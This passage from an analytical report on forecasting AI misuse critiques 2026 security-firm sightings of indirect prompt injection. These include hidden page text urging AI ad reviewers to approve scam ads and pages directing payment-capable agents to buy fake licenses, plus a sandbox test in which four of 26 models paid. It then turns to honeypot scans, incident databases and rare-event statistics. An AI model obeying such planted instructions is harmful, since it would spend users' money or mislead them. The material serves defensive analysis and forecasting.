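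Even that calculation assumes that each page is a separate decision by a separate person, so the 87 would need to come from 87 unrelated sites. In the October 2025 data, the average affected host had 34 affected pages, and one host had 2,180 injections. A single site owner who adds a destructive joke to a page template could therefore produce the entire rise. The size of the archive also varies from month to month, so it matters whether the 32% refers to the number of malicious pages or to their share of all pages.

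If the number of attacks kept rising by 32% every three months, it would triple in a year. But data from two months isn't enough to tell steady growth from a single jump, and because the starting number is very low, malicious instructions would still be on very few pages even if it tripled.

### The sightings of 2026

Web archives don't contain email or the private forums where criminals trade tools. Security companies see some of this material, and several published reports on it during 2026. Some of those reports describe the same attackers, so they aren't all independent confirmations.

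Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a report in March with twelve short cases and a longer account of a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which it had first reported in December 2025. The advertisement's page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. They are hard to explain as a prank, since the page was selling to human victims and approval would help it do so. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which the trick had worked on a deployed ad checker, so this case counts as an attempt, step 4 on the scale for grading cases.

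Unit 42 also broke down the attacks it detected by aim, again giving percentages without counts. Data destruction made up 14.2%. The closest category in the Common Crawl study, instructions to run harmful commands, made up about 1%. Unit 42 uses data collected by its own systems, which evidently contain a different mix of attacks from a general archive. A forecaster who took either share as the share for "the web" could be off by a factor of ten or more.

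Forcepoint followed in April with ten live sites. Sewani calls several of them fraud or theft, but the details often fit a milder interpretation. For example, one instruction that Sewani calls "sophisticated" tells the model to write a poem about corn. The one aimed at stealing an API key (a password that lets software use a service) also tells AI readers not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the answer to a hacking puzzle. Its author may have been trying to stop players from cheating with a chatbot.

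At least one of the ten, a pumpkin-themed site that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, was already on Unit 42's list in March. Sewani considers it a weapon ready for use, but the PayPal account is named after a companion site, which a thief would have more reason to avoid than someone making a joke. A second site, which hides a line sending visitors to its own address, closely matches a template that the Common Crawl study found on one host, so it is probably a repeat too. Sewani takes shared templates as a sign of organized tooling, but people also copy jokes from one another, which would produce much the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the reports from Google and Forcepoint and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

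In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* provided better evidence of an attack. It describes a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library, a package of reusable code. Hidden text on the site told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 license, by card or in cryptocurrency. The attacker had filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the error would find it. Zscaler traced the site to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing service, with ten repositories that linked to similar sites.

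One of the ten was a running-shoe site that Unit 42 had listed in March as a separate case, so the attacker was not entirely new. Unlike Unit 42, Zscaler established that a single operator was running at least ten traps for agents that can make payments. This is stronger evidence of intent than any number of isolated pages, though it still concerns only one operator. Zscaler's other case, a copy of a cryptocurrency site with hidden text calling it the authoritative original, has no known link to the first.

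Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit and ran it with 26 different models in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Four of the models paid. The fake cryptocurrency site fooled two models when they didn't have the real site for comparison, and none when they did. These results do not contradict the 1.6% compliance rate in the Common Crawl study, because Zscaler counted models rather than trials and tested a scam that presents the payment as part of the agent's own task.

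Zscaler called this "measurable real-world impact", although no real money moved in its tests. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reported that none matched the amount the site requested. The campaign is therefore a confirmed attempt with no known victim. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless describes the attacks as "resulting in financial losses". A count of harms based on the OECD's database would therefore include one that nobody has observed.

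Later that month, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that criminals sell prompt-injection tools in closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The calendar invitations are the most worrying because they can enter the victim's calendar automatically, and an assistant may then read them without the victim clicking anything.

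This evidence comes from sellers, not from web pages. Among ordinary software flaws, inclusion in a criminal exploit kit was by far the strongest sign of exploitation. But those kits contained exploits that worked, and Proofpoint doubts whether an AI agent would process the instructions in one of the PDFs. The company had not seen attackers use hidden text in email regularly or at scale, and it suspects attackers have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. Without signs that customers use the tools, the case does not reach step 8.

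News stories that repeat earlier reports inflate the apparent number of sightings. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered Proofpoint's findings in August, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covered Zscaler's under Zscaler's own title. A news search would turn up four reports, two of which repeat the other two.

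In October the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails that carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. Barracuda observes email traffic, which Common Crawl can't cover, and its data doesn't overlap with any of the web reports, so this is an independent sighting. It doesn't show a rise, though, because Barracuda gave no figure for the size of the campaign and its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside emails in July 2025.

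The independent evidence from 2026 is thus smaller than the number of reports suggests. It includes one scam that tried to fool ad reviewers, one operator with ten or more payment traps, one fake cryptocurrency site, some tool sellers and one email campaign of unknown size. All of them were after money, unlike most of what the archive searches found, and none had a confirmed victim.

### Scanning for exposed AI servers

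Other attackers look for AI systems directly. Many organizations run language models on their own servers with free software such as Ollama, and some leave those servers open to the internet. Researchers measure interest in these servers with honeypots that imitate them and record every visitor.

The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days. They sent harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 model endpoints, where software can query a model. GreyNoise believes the scan was meant to find badly configured servers that would give free use of commercial models. It attributes the scan to a professional attacker because the same IP addresses had a long record of attempts to exploit other software. It believes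 a smaller campaign in the same data was probably the work of security researchers or bounty hunters.

*First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a security newsletter, treated the scan as a turning point. The attacker's record makes an innocent explanation unlikely. But one person with a script may well have produced all 80,469 sessions, which came from two addresses, so the count is evidence of effort and not of how many attackers are interested.

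Later data show broader interest. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran a honeypot that imitates Ollama on cloud and university networks for 84 days. They recorded 290,887 interactions, about 3,500 a day, from 2,793 addresses. Most visitors were automated programs that checked what the server was and which models it had. Some tried to install cryptocurrency miners, exhaust the server's resources or inject prompts. One operator can use many addresses, so 2,793 is an upper limit on the number of visitors.

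The classic test of whether scanning predicts attack found that it often doesn't. Panjwani, Tan and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors*, compared scans with attacks on machines at the University of Maryland. According to Network Computing's *Security Expert Finds Port Scans Not Tied To Hack Attacks*, they exposed two computers with 25 known flaws. Only about 5% of the attacks came after just a port scan, which checks what services a machine offers. Internet News' *Do Hackers Look Before They Leap?* (2005) reported that more than half followed no scan of any kind. When an attack did follow a scan, the attacker had usually also run a vulnerability scan, which looks for specific flaws.

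Those percentages are the share of attacks that were preceded by scans. A forecaster who has seen a scan needs the probability that an attack will follow, which can be quite different. The Maryland team found that a port scan and a vulnerability scan from the same address were a good sign that an attack from that address would follow. The scan that GreyNoise saw is more like this combination than like a port scan alone, because it tested whether each server would answer.

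GreyNoise has also studied whether bursts of scanning and attack traffic come before the announcement of a new software flaw. In its first study, from 2025, GreyNoise found that 80% of 216 spikes were followed within six weeks by the announcement of a new flaw in the same technology. Its newer study covered 104 surges over 103 days against routers, firewalls and similar equipment from 18 makers. CyberScoop's *Network 'background noise' may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* reported that about half were followed within three weeks by a disclosure from the same maker, and Cybersecurity Dive reported nearly two-thirds within six weeks. GreyNoise's founder, Andrew Morris, overstated this when he told CyberScoop it is "like clockwork", since about half the surges had no such disclosure within three weeks.

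We still need to know how often such disclosures happen without a surge. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* counts 33 flaws from 16 families of vendors. If those disclosures had fallen at random over the 103 days, about a third of all three-week periods for a given vendor would have contained one anyway. The background rate could be higher, since large vendors often announce flaws. GreyNoise reports that statistical tests confirmed the pattern, so surges probably do help predict disclosures, but raising the chance of a disclosure from a third to a half corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about two.

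There is little basis for applying even that pattern to AI servers. In the 2025 study, it held only for equipment at the edge of company networks, and what followed was the announcement of a flaw, not a wave of attacks. The people scanning for AI servers also had a different goal from those who hide instructions in web pages. Someone who finds an open server can run a model at the owner's expense and hide behind the owner's account. The scans should therefore noticeably raise a forecast of stolen AI access but barely affect one of indirect prompt injection.

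## Correcting incident databases and company reports for what they miss

Web scans and honeypots mostly record attempts. To learn how often AI attacks harm somebody, forecasters usually turn to incident databases, which depend on victims, journalists and editors to report and record cases. AI companies also have their own records of what attackers ask their models to do. Both sources miss many cases, and the share they miss changes over time, so a rising count may reflect more misuse, fewer missed cases, or both.

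### Two databases with different rules

The AI Incident Database is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether to include it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that just 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, mostly articles they had happened to read.

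The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and largely automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly |
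| What happens to potential harms | Editors list them separately as "issues" | The monitor lists them separately as "hazards" |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Size in November 2026 | Incident numbers up to at least 1828 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards |

The definitions matter most for attacks that fail. If defenders stop a break-in at the last moment, the AI Incident Database can list it as an incident because it was a near harm, while the OECD would at most call it a hazard. Attacks are also hard to pick out within the AI Incident Database because, according to Krawczyk and colleagues, most entries lack the optional labels for details such as the attacker's intent. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes one remedy, in which language models label every entry.

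The OECD's total is ten times larger partly because it counts more kinds of things. In mid-2026 more than a third of its entries were hazards. In November it listed a police commissioner's warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks in Hyderabad as a hazard, and 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident. The monitor also groups articles only within a four-day window, so a story that resurfaces a week later can become a new event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches, which fell to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

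Both collections are growing quickly. The OECD total was about 17,629 in mid-September 2026, so the monitor added some 1,300 entries in eight weeks. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new incidents in the AI Incident Database for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). Judging by the incident numbers, the database added about 210 more by mid-November.

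Atherton warns against reading these entries as evidence of an acceleration. Reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search for older local cases that the foreign press had ignored. Judging by the titles in his list, 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. They include 14 of the 25 that he grouped as political influence operations, so his search more than doubled that category.

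### Three things in one count

A count of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of being reported

Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure and harm for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025.

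The number of entries rose sixfold. Exposure tripled and harm per conversation fell by almost half, so the chance that a harmful conversation led to an entry must have risen by a factor of about 3.6 (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 is about 6). Each conversation was probably becoming safer, but someone who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. These figures are rough because they assume that what OpenAI reported about ChatGPT holds for every chatbot, and because the number of entries started at only 2.

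The chance that a case is reported is usually low because it depends on six steps. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone. The report must then reach the database, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half the cases that reached each step passed it, the database would contain 1 case in 64. Recognising that an attack used AI is probably the hardest step. Google linked the zero-day exploit of May 2026 to AI only because the exploit's makers had left traces in the code.

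Exposure is also harder to estimate for attacks than for accidents, because attackers don't announce their attempts and victims rarely report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were causing more data breaches. The AI Incident Database had one matching case in the first year and two in the second. Data from the telecoms company Verizon showed breaches at large financial firms falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and to changes in which organizations contribute data, and rightly declined to identify a trend.

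### The six-phase method

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows its approach from epidemiologists, who also work with late and incomplete reports. It corrects the counts in the AI Incident Database in three steps, then assigns each period to a phase.

1. They correct for delay. If 40% of incidents usually come to light within a month, and 10 are known for last month, the best estimate of the true number is 25.
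2. They adjust for exposure, using miles driven for self-driving cars and a stand-in for the availability of software for deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI.
3. They adjust for media attention. For deepfakes they use a regression, a statistical model that estimates how incidents vary with Google searches for the word, and take out the part of the count that the searches explain.
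4. They compare the corrected level with its long-run average, check whether it is rising, and assign a phase by fixed rules.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has reported a case, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases, at a very low rate for the exposure |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use of the system |
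| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls keep cases infrequent and mild |

An attack wave should appear as rapid expansion. Adjusting for media attention could hide a wave, though, because people also search for "deepfake" when deepfakes are really spreading. The regression can't separate those searches from ones made out of curiosity, so it may remove part of the rise it is supposed to reveal. In the deepfake data, a typical increase in searches went with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.121).

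Abraham and colleagues want a panel of experts to decide the phase, with the statistical calculation as only one input. Their test on self-driving cars shows why.

### The test on self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. These reports form an unusually complete record to compare with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 cases from July 2014 to February 2025.

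The monthly numbers from the two sources had a correlation of r = 0.123. Pearson's r ranges from −1 (a perfect inverse linear relationship) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect direct one). Its square shows that each series accounts for 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database's series by two months gave the best match but raised r only to 0.199, so slow news coverage was not the main reason the sources differed.

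Abraham and colleagues then assigned phases to each source separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two raters achieve:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, so the database said almost nothing about the phase that California's records implied. (The paper counts 85 months of overlap, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, so either the dates or the count must be wrong.)

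The test was somewhat harsh on the database, which had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months could never match because California had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance. That gives a κ of roughly 0.15, which is better but still poor. The sources also cover different events. The database includes allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance and a wildfire incident involving the navigation app Waze, neither of which would be in a California collision report.

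A more worrying failure came in October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The risk signal in the AI Incident Database rose because the suspension was big news, so a forecaster who relied on the database would have got even the direction of the change wrong.

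The researchers did better by reading the reports. They identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's departure in 2023 as the points when exposure changed. But they already knew the industry's history, and the California data are in the same paper, so this wasn't a blind test of expert judgment.

Complete reports and a mileage figure make the question much easier to answer. Mengesha and colleagues used national crash reports, which are also mandatory. Crashes involving self-driving cars rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

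### Did the database foresee the deepfake wave?

Deepfakes have no official record to compare with. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the corrected risk signal shifted upward in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. If an analyst could have seen that shift when it happened, the database would have given about a year's warning.

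The exposure measure is weak. The researchers estimated how available deepfake software was by counting GitHub stars, the bookmarks that users give to projects they like, for eight programs, and halving each star's weight every two years. But a curious programmer can star a program without ever making a deepfake, and a fraudster who pays for a voice-cloning service leaves no star. From February to September 2025 the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, its highest rate, yet a more detailed version of the analysis labelled the period "rare, mitigated" because the stars had multiplied too.

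The date of the break isn't stable either. The researchers found it with an algorithm that splits a series where its average level changes and applies a penalty for each split. A check with the same penalty and half-life for stars as the main analysis put the break in September 2021. With a lower penalty, the algorithm made more splits, and the big jump came in January 2023. In that version, the risk during 2022 was no higher than before mid-2020, so there was no year of warning.

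Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but give no release dates. Both projects appear to date from 2023, more than a year after the break in March 2022. If so, they can't have caused it, though they may have contributed to the surge in raw counts.

The algorithm also had the whole series, including the surge. An analyst in June 2022 would have had only three months of data after the supposed break. Over three months, about one incident would be expected at the old rate of about 0.3 a month, and about two at the late 2021 and 2022 rate of about 0.7. Even if the rate had not changed, there was about a 23% chance of seeing two or more. By the end of 2022 the evidence would have been better, with about ten incidents in 15 months compared with the four or five expected at the old rate. But the analyst would have needed a reason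 to start counting in October 2021, and the incidents would have had to be in the database already.

A series of incidents that looks complete today may have had large gaps at the time. Abraham and colleagues calculated that 97.7% of deepfake incidents since 2021 came to light within four months, with a median delay of one day. That seems to be the delay before the first news report, since editors often take far longer to add a case. Of the 27 scam and impersonation cases that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, at least 11 had happened before January.

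The deepfake study therefore doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the wave from the database. Testing that would mean fixing the settings in advance, then running the method on saved copies of the database from each month, for many types of incident, to see how often it raised a false alarm. Even with data up to September 2025, the study's three forecasting models gave widely different predictions for the following year, of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 deepfake incidents a month.

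The database can also create some of the attention it has to correct for. In February 2026, Atherton wrote in one of the database's blog posts that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues report that four days later the *Guardian* ran an article about fraud "on an industrial scale" and called the blog post a study. Coverage like that prompts people to look for more cases and submit them.

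### What 832 banned accounts can show

An AI company can study misuse without waiting for press reports, because its own logs contain the attackers' requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE's catalog of attackers' techniques and gives the account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the kind of attacker, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

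A difference of that size among 832 accounts is very unlikely to be chance, but the accounts are not a random sample. Anthropic selected them from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to analyse, so the mix depends on what its investigators managed to find and document.

The odds that a documented account was at least medium risk rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. Risky accounts may have become 2.5 times as common relative to low-risk ones. The same rise could also have occurred with no change in the attackers, if Anthropic became 2.5 times as likely to catch and document a risky account relative to a low-risk one. If that relative chance rose by half, the real increase in risky accounts relative to low-risk ones would be about 1.7 times.

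Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they think attackers have changed too, citing a shift in the accounts' requests. Requests related to finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and those for automated data theft by 6.2%, while those for building tools and malware fell by 12%. Attackers who have moved from writing malware to working inside a victim's network would be more dangerous.

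But those changes are small next to a jump of 23 percentage points in the risk ratings. The study also reports that the most common techniques hardly changed over the year, and that the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, which adds points for each kind of evidence, so an investigator who learns more about an attacker's intentions or victims can raise the score without the attacker doing anything different. Counting techniques would not solve this, because GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 but used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

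The study also says that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The 33% and 56% can't support that, because a share can rise while the total falls. To show growth, Anthropic would need to publish how many accounts it investigated in each half, how many it banned and how many people were using Claude. It would also need to link accounts run by the same person, since one attacker can open several.

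Some real shift towards riskier use is likely, because the change in requests points the same way as the scores and Anthropic's later report that lone individuals were running AI-driven intrusions. The size of the shift is unknown. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches has similar findings about attackers' use of AI, but those findings came from Anthropic's data, so they are not independent confirmation.

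### What forecasters would need from a reporting scheme

California's rules for self-driving cars come close to a workable model, since they require companies to report both collisions and miles driven. An equivalent for AI misuse would start by defining precisely which events to count, including failed attempts. AI companies would report the attacks they found, along with how many accounts were active and how many they had investigated. Companies that found no attacks would have to say so, because otherwise nobody could tell whether they had found none or had failed to report.

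Each case would need separate dates for the attack, its detection and its entry in the record. The scheme would also keep old versions of its data, so that forecasters could test their methods on what people knew at the time. Cases with the same operator would share a label, so that forecasters wouldn't mistake one attacker's repeated attacks for a wider trend.

Detection will keep improving, and a scheme shouldn't discourage that. When a company introduces a new detector, it could run the old one alongside it for a few months, or run the new one on stored logs from before the change. Either would show how much of a rise came from the new detector. The 33% and 56% would be much easier to interpret if Anthropic had rescored its first half-year with the tools and information it had in the second.

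Epidemiologists estimate how many cases a reporting system misses with a method called capture-recapture, which compares two lists of cases. Suppose one list has 100 attacks, another has 60, and 20 are on both. The second list contains a fifth of the attacks on the first. If it also contains about a fifth of all attacks, the total is about 300. The method works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend on the news, so they overlap too much and would make the estimated total too low. A company's logs and a survey of victims would be a better pair.

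Existing laws don't provide most of this. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU requires some AI companies to report serious incidents but doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's frontier AI law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a handful of developers and the most serious incidents, and they don't require publication either. According to the OECD's monitor, Australia announced an AI regulator in November 2026 that will require rapid incident reporting, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website. A reporting deadline would reduce the delays, but forecasters would still need the regulator to publish the reports and collect figures on exposure.

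## Estimating a rate from no cases, one case or a few

Reporting on most AI attacks will stay incomplete for some time. A forecaster may have one confirmed case of a technique, or none, and still need to estimate how many to expect next year. A count that small can't establish the rate precisely, but it makes some rates implausible.

### The Poisson model

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing y cases in a period when the average is μ:

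P(y) = e^(−μ) × μ^y / y!

Here e is about 2.718 and y! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to y (0! is 1). If a technique causes two attacks a year on average, 14% of years will have none and 5% will have five or more, even if nothing about the attackers changes.

The model assumes that attacks happen independently of one another and at a constant rate over the period. *The Poisson Distribution* (2003), a set of course notes for epidemiologists, reproduces the classic data that fit it, on soldiers killed by horse kicks. Ten army corps lost 122 men over 20 years, or 0.61 per corps per year. The model predicts that 108.7 of the 200 corps-years would pass without a death, and 109 did. One corps lost four men in a single year, but chance is enough to explain this, since the model predicts about 0.7 corps-years with four or more deaths.

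Attackers copy one another, so AI attacks are unlikely to fit a Poisson model as closely as deaths from horse kicks do. The model is still a useful starting point because the uncertainty it gives is usually a minimum, and copying makes the real uncertainty larger.

### No cases and one case

If 12 months pass without a confirmed victim of hidden payment instructions, the "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound of 3 cases a year. At that rate, a year with no cases would have a probability of e^(−3), or about 5%, and higher rates would make it even less likely. Two years without a case would lower the bound to 1.5 a year. If investigators had watched 1,000 companies for a year and found no attacks, the bound would be 3 attacks per 1,000 companies a year.

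One case in a year also sets a lower limit on the rate. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.57 attacks a year, or from one attack in 40 years to one every nine weeks. At the lower rate, the chance of seeing one or more cases in a year is 2.5%, and at the upper rate, the chance of seeing one or fewer is also 2.5%.

| Cases in a year | Lower 95% limit | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
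| 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 | 122 |

The upper limit for no cases is 3.7 here instead of 3 because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end. *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, a page of course notes from McMaster University, shows that these limits are slightly cautious, since they contain the true rate more than 95% of the time.

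The intervals also hold only if the forecaster chose what to count before seeing the result, but people often start counting because a case has appeared. If a forecaster follows 20 techniques, each of which causes one attack every ten years on average, the chance of at least one attack in any given year is 86%. A technique with one case that year will look as if it causes one attack a year, ten times its true rate.

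*The Poisson Distribution* gives a medical example of this. In 1989 a Canadian newspaper reported that leukemia had tripled near a nuclear plant. The underlying study covered five nuclear sites and had found two cases near this one, where 0.57 would be normal. That is a ratio of 3.5, with an interval from 0.4 to 12.6. Another site's ratio, based on 18 cases, was much more precise but only 1.4, and it appeared in the story's last paragraph. The chance of two or more cases where 0.57 are expected is 11%. If all five sites had that chance, the probability that at least one would produce such a headline would be 44%.

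### Adding a prior

A forecaster usually knows something about a technique before the first case, if only how often similar techniques have caught on. Bayes' rule can combine that knowledge with the new count. For a Poisson rate, the easiest prior is a gamma distribution, whose two parameters act like a number of cases already seen and the length of time over which they were seen. To update it, the forecaster adds the new cases to the first parameter and the new time to the second. The mean rate is the first divided by the second.

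A prior of Gamma(0.5, 1 year) is equivalent to having seen half a case in one year. If one case occurs in the following year, the posterior is Gamma(1.5, 2 years), with a mean of 0.75 cases a year. The chance of no cases in the year after that is (2/3)^1.5, or 54%, so the chance of at least one is 46%. Ignoring the prior and assuming a rate of exactly one case a year would give 63%.

The same prior shows how much a first case should change a forecast. Before any data, it gives a 29% chance of at least one case in the coming year. The chance for the following year falls to 18% after a year with no cases and rises to 46% after a year with one. That is a substantial increase, but another case is still slightly less likely than not.

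Other priors are just as defensible:

| Prior | Mean before | Mean after one case in a year | Chance of at least one more next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.5, 5 years) | 0.1 a year | 0.25 a year | 21% |
| Gamma(0.5, 1 year) | 0.5 a year | 0.75 a year | 46% |
| Gamma(2, 1 year) | 2 a year | 1.5 a year | 70% |

The first prior might suit someone who has seen many demonstrated attacks lead to no real misuse, and the last might suit someone who thinks that criminals already have a motive and the tools. The one case narrows the gap between the means of these two priors from a factor of 20 to a factor of six. Ten cases in ten years would bring all three means to between 0.7 and 1.1 a year. But AI systems change too fast to wait ten years, so a forecaster should publish the prior with the forecast and show how a different prior would change the result.

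### Two cases one year and six the next

An increase from two cases one year to six the next can happen by chance even if the underlying rate stays the same. If the rate is constant, each of the eight cases is equally likely to fall in either year, and the chance that six or more fall in the second year is 37 in 256, or 14%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the second year's rate to the first year's runs from about 0.5 to 30, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost half to a thirtyfold rise.

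This result doesn't show that the rate stayed the same. A split of exactly two and six is 2.8 times as likely if the rate tripled as if it stayed constant. This is weak evidence of growth, so a forecaster should consider growth slightly more likely than before.

Use of AI can also grow between the two years. If twice as many AI agents were running in the second year and each faced the same risk, we would expect two thirds of the cases to fall in that year. The chance of six or more out of eight would then be 47%, so the apparent tripling would be almost no evidence that each agent's risk had risen.

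Five cases followed by 15 would pass the usual two-sided test, because a constant rate would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. A forecaster who wants a good chance of detecting real growth needs more cases. According to a table in *The Poisson Distribution*, an 80% chance of confirming a true tripling requires an expected 8 cases in the first period and 23 in the second. A doubling requires about 24 and 47. Starting from two cases a year, that would take twelve years of data on each side of the change. A tenfold rise requires only about 1 case and then 11, so it should be clear within a year.

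### Attacks that nobody reports

The calculations so far assume that every attack is reported. If people report only one attack in ten, the reported rate is a tenth of the true one. A year without reports still puts an upper bound of 3 a year on the reported rate, but the bound on the true rate is 3 divided by 0.1, or 30 a year. With one report in a year, the interval for the true rate runs from about 0.25 to 56 attacks a year.

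With so little reporting, a year without reports is very weak evidence that attacks are rare. Under the Gamma(0.5, 1 year) prior, it lowers the chance of an attack next year only from 29% to 28%, compared with 18% if people reported every attack. One report during the year raises the chance of an attack next year to 62%, but the chance of another report next year is only 12%. A forecast is therefore hard to score unless it specifies whether it predicts an attack or a report.

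The detection rate is usually the largest source of uncertainty because more reports reduce the Poisson uncertainty but not the uncertainty about detection. With 100 reports, the Poisson limits are 81 and 122, which differ by a factor of 1.5. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016), a study of American data breaches, cites surveys in which between 60% and 89% of security incidents went unreported. If that range held for AI attacks, 100 reports could mean from about 200 to 1,100 attacks, after allowing for the Poisson limits.

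Even that range may be too optimistic, and Edwards and colleagues warn that the surveys were informal. In the self-harm case that Mengesha and colleagues studied, the AI Incident Database had only about one entry for every 330,000 harmful conversations in 2025. A ransomware attack that closes a hospital is far easier to notice than a bad conversation with a chatbot. A detection rate estimated for one kind of harm can therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude when applied to another.

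The detection rate can also rise or fall over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but that incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that under-reporting probably far outweighs the extra reports from public interest. A forecaster who can't estimate the detection rate can give a forecast for each of several possible values. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends giving bounds on harm rates that widen as the assumed share of unreported incidents grows.

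### When cases come in clusters

The Poisson model also fails when cases arrive in groups. One campaign may hit many victims, and each victim may generate several news stories. According to Abraham and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, more than four reports per incident. Counting incidents instead of reports removes only part of the duplication. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately.

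Counting each report as a separate case can ruin a test for growth. Suppose the two cases in the first year and the six in the second each led to four reports. Counting reports gives 8 and 24, and the probability of a split this uneven at a constant rate drops from 14% to 0.35%. The evidence looks about 40 times stronger, even though there are still only eight cases.

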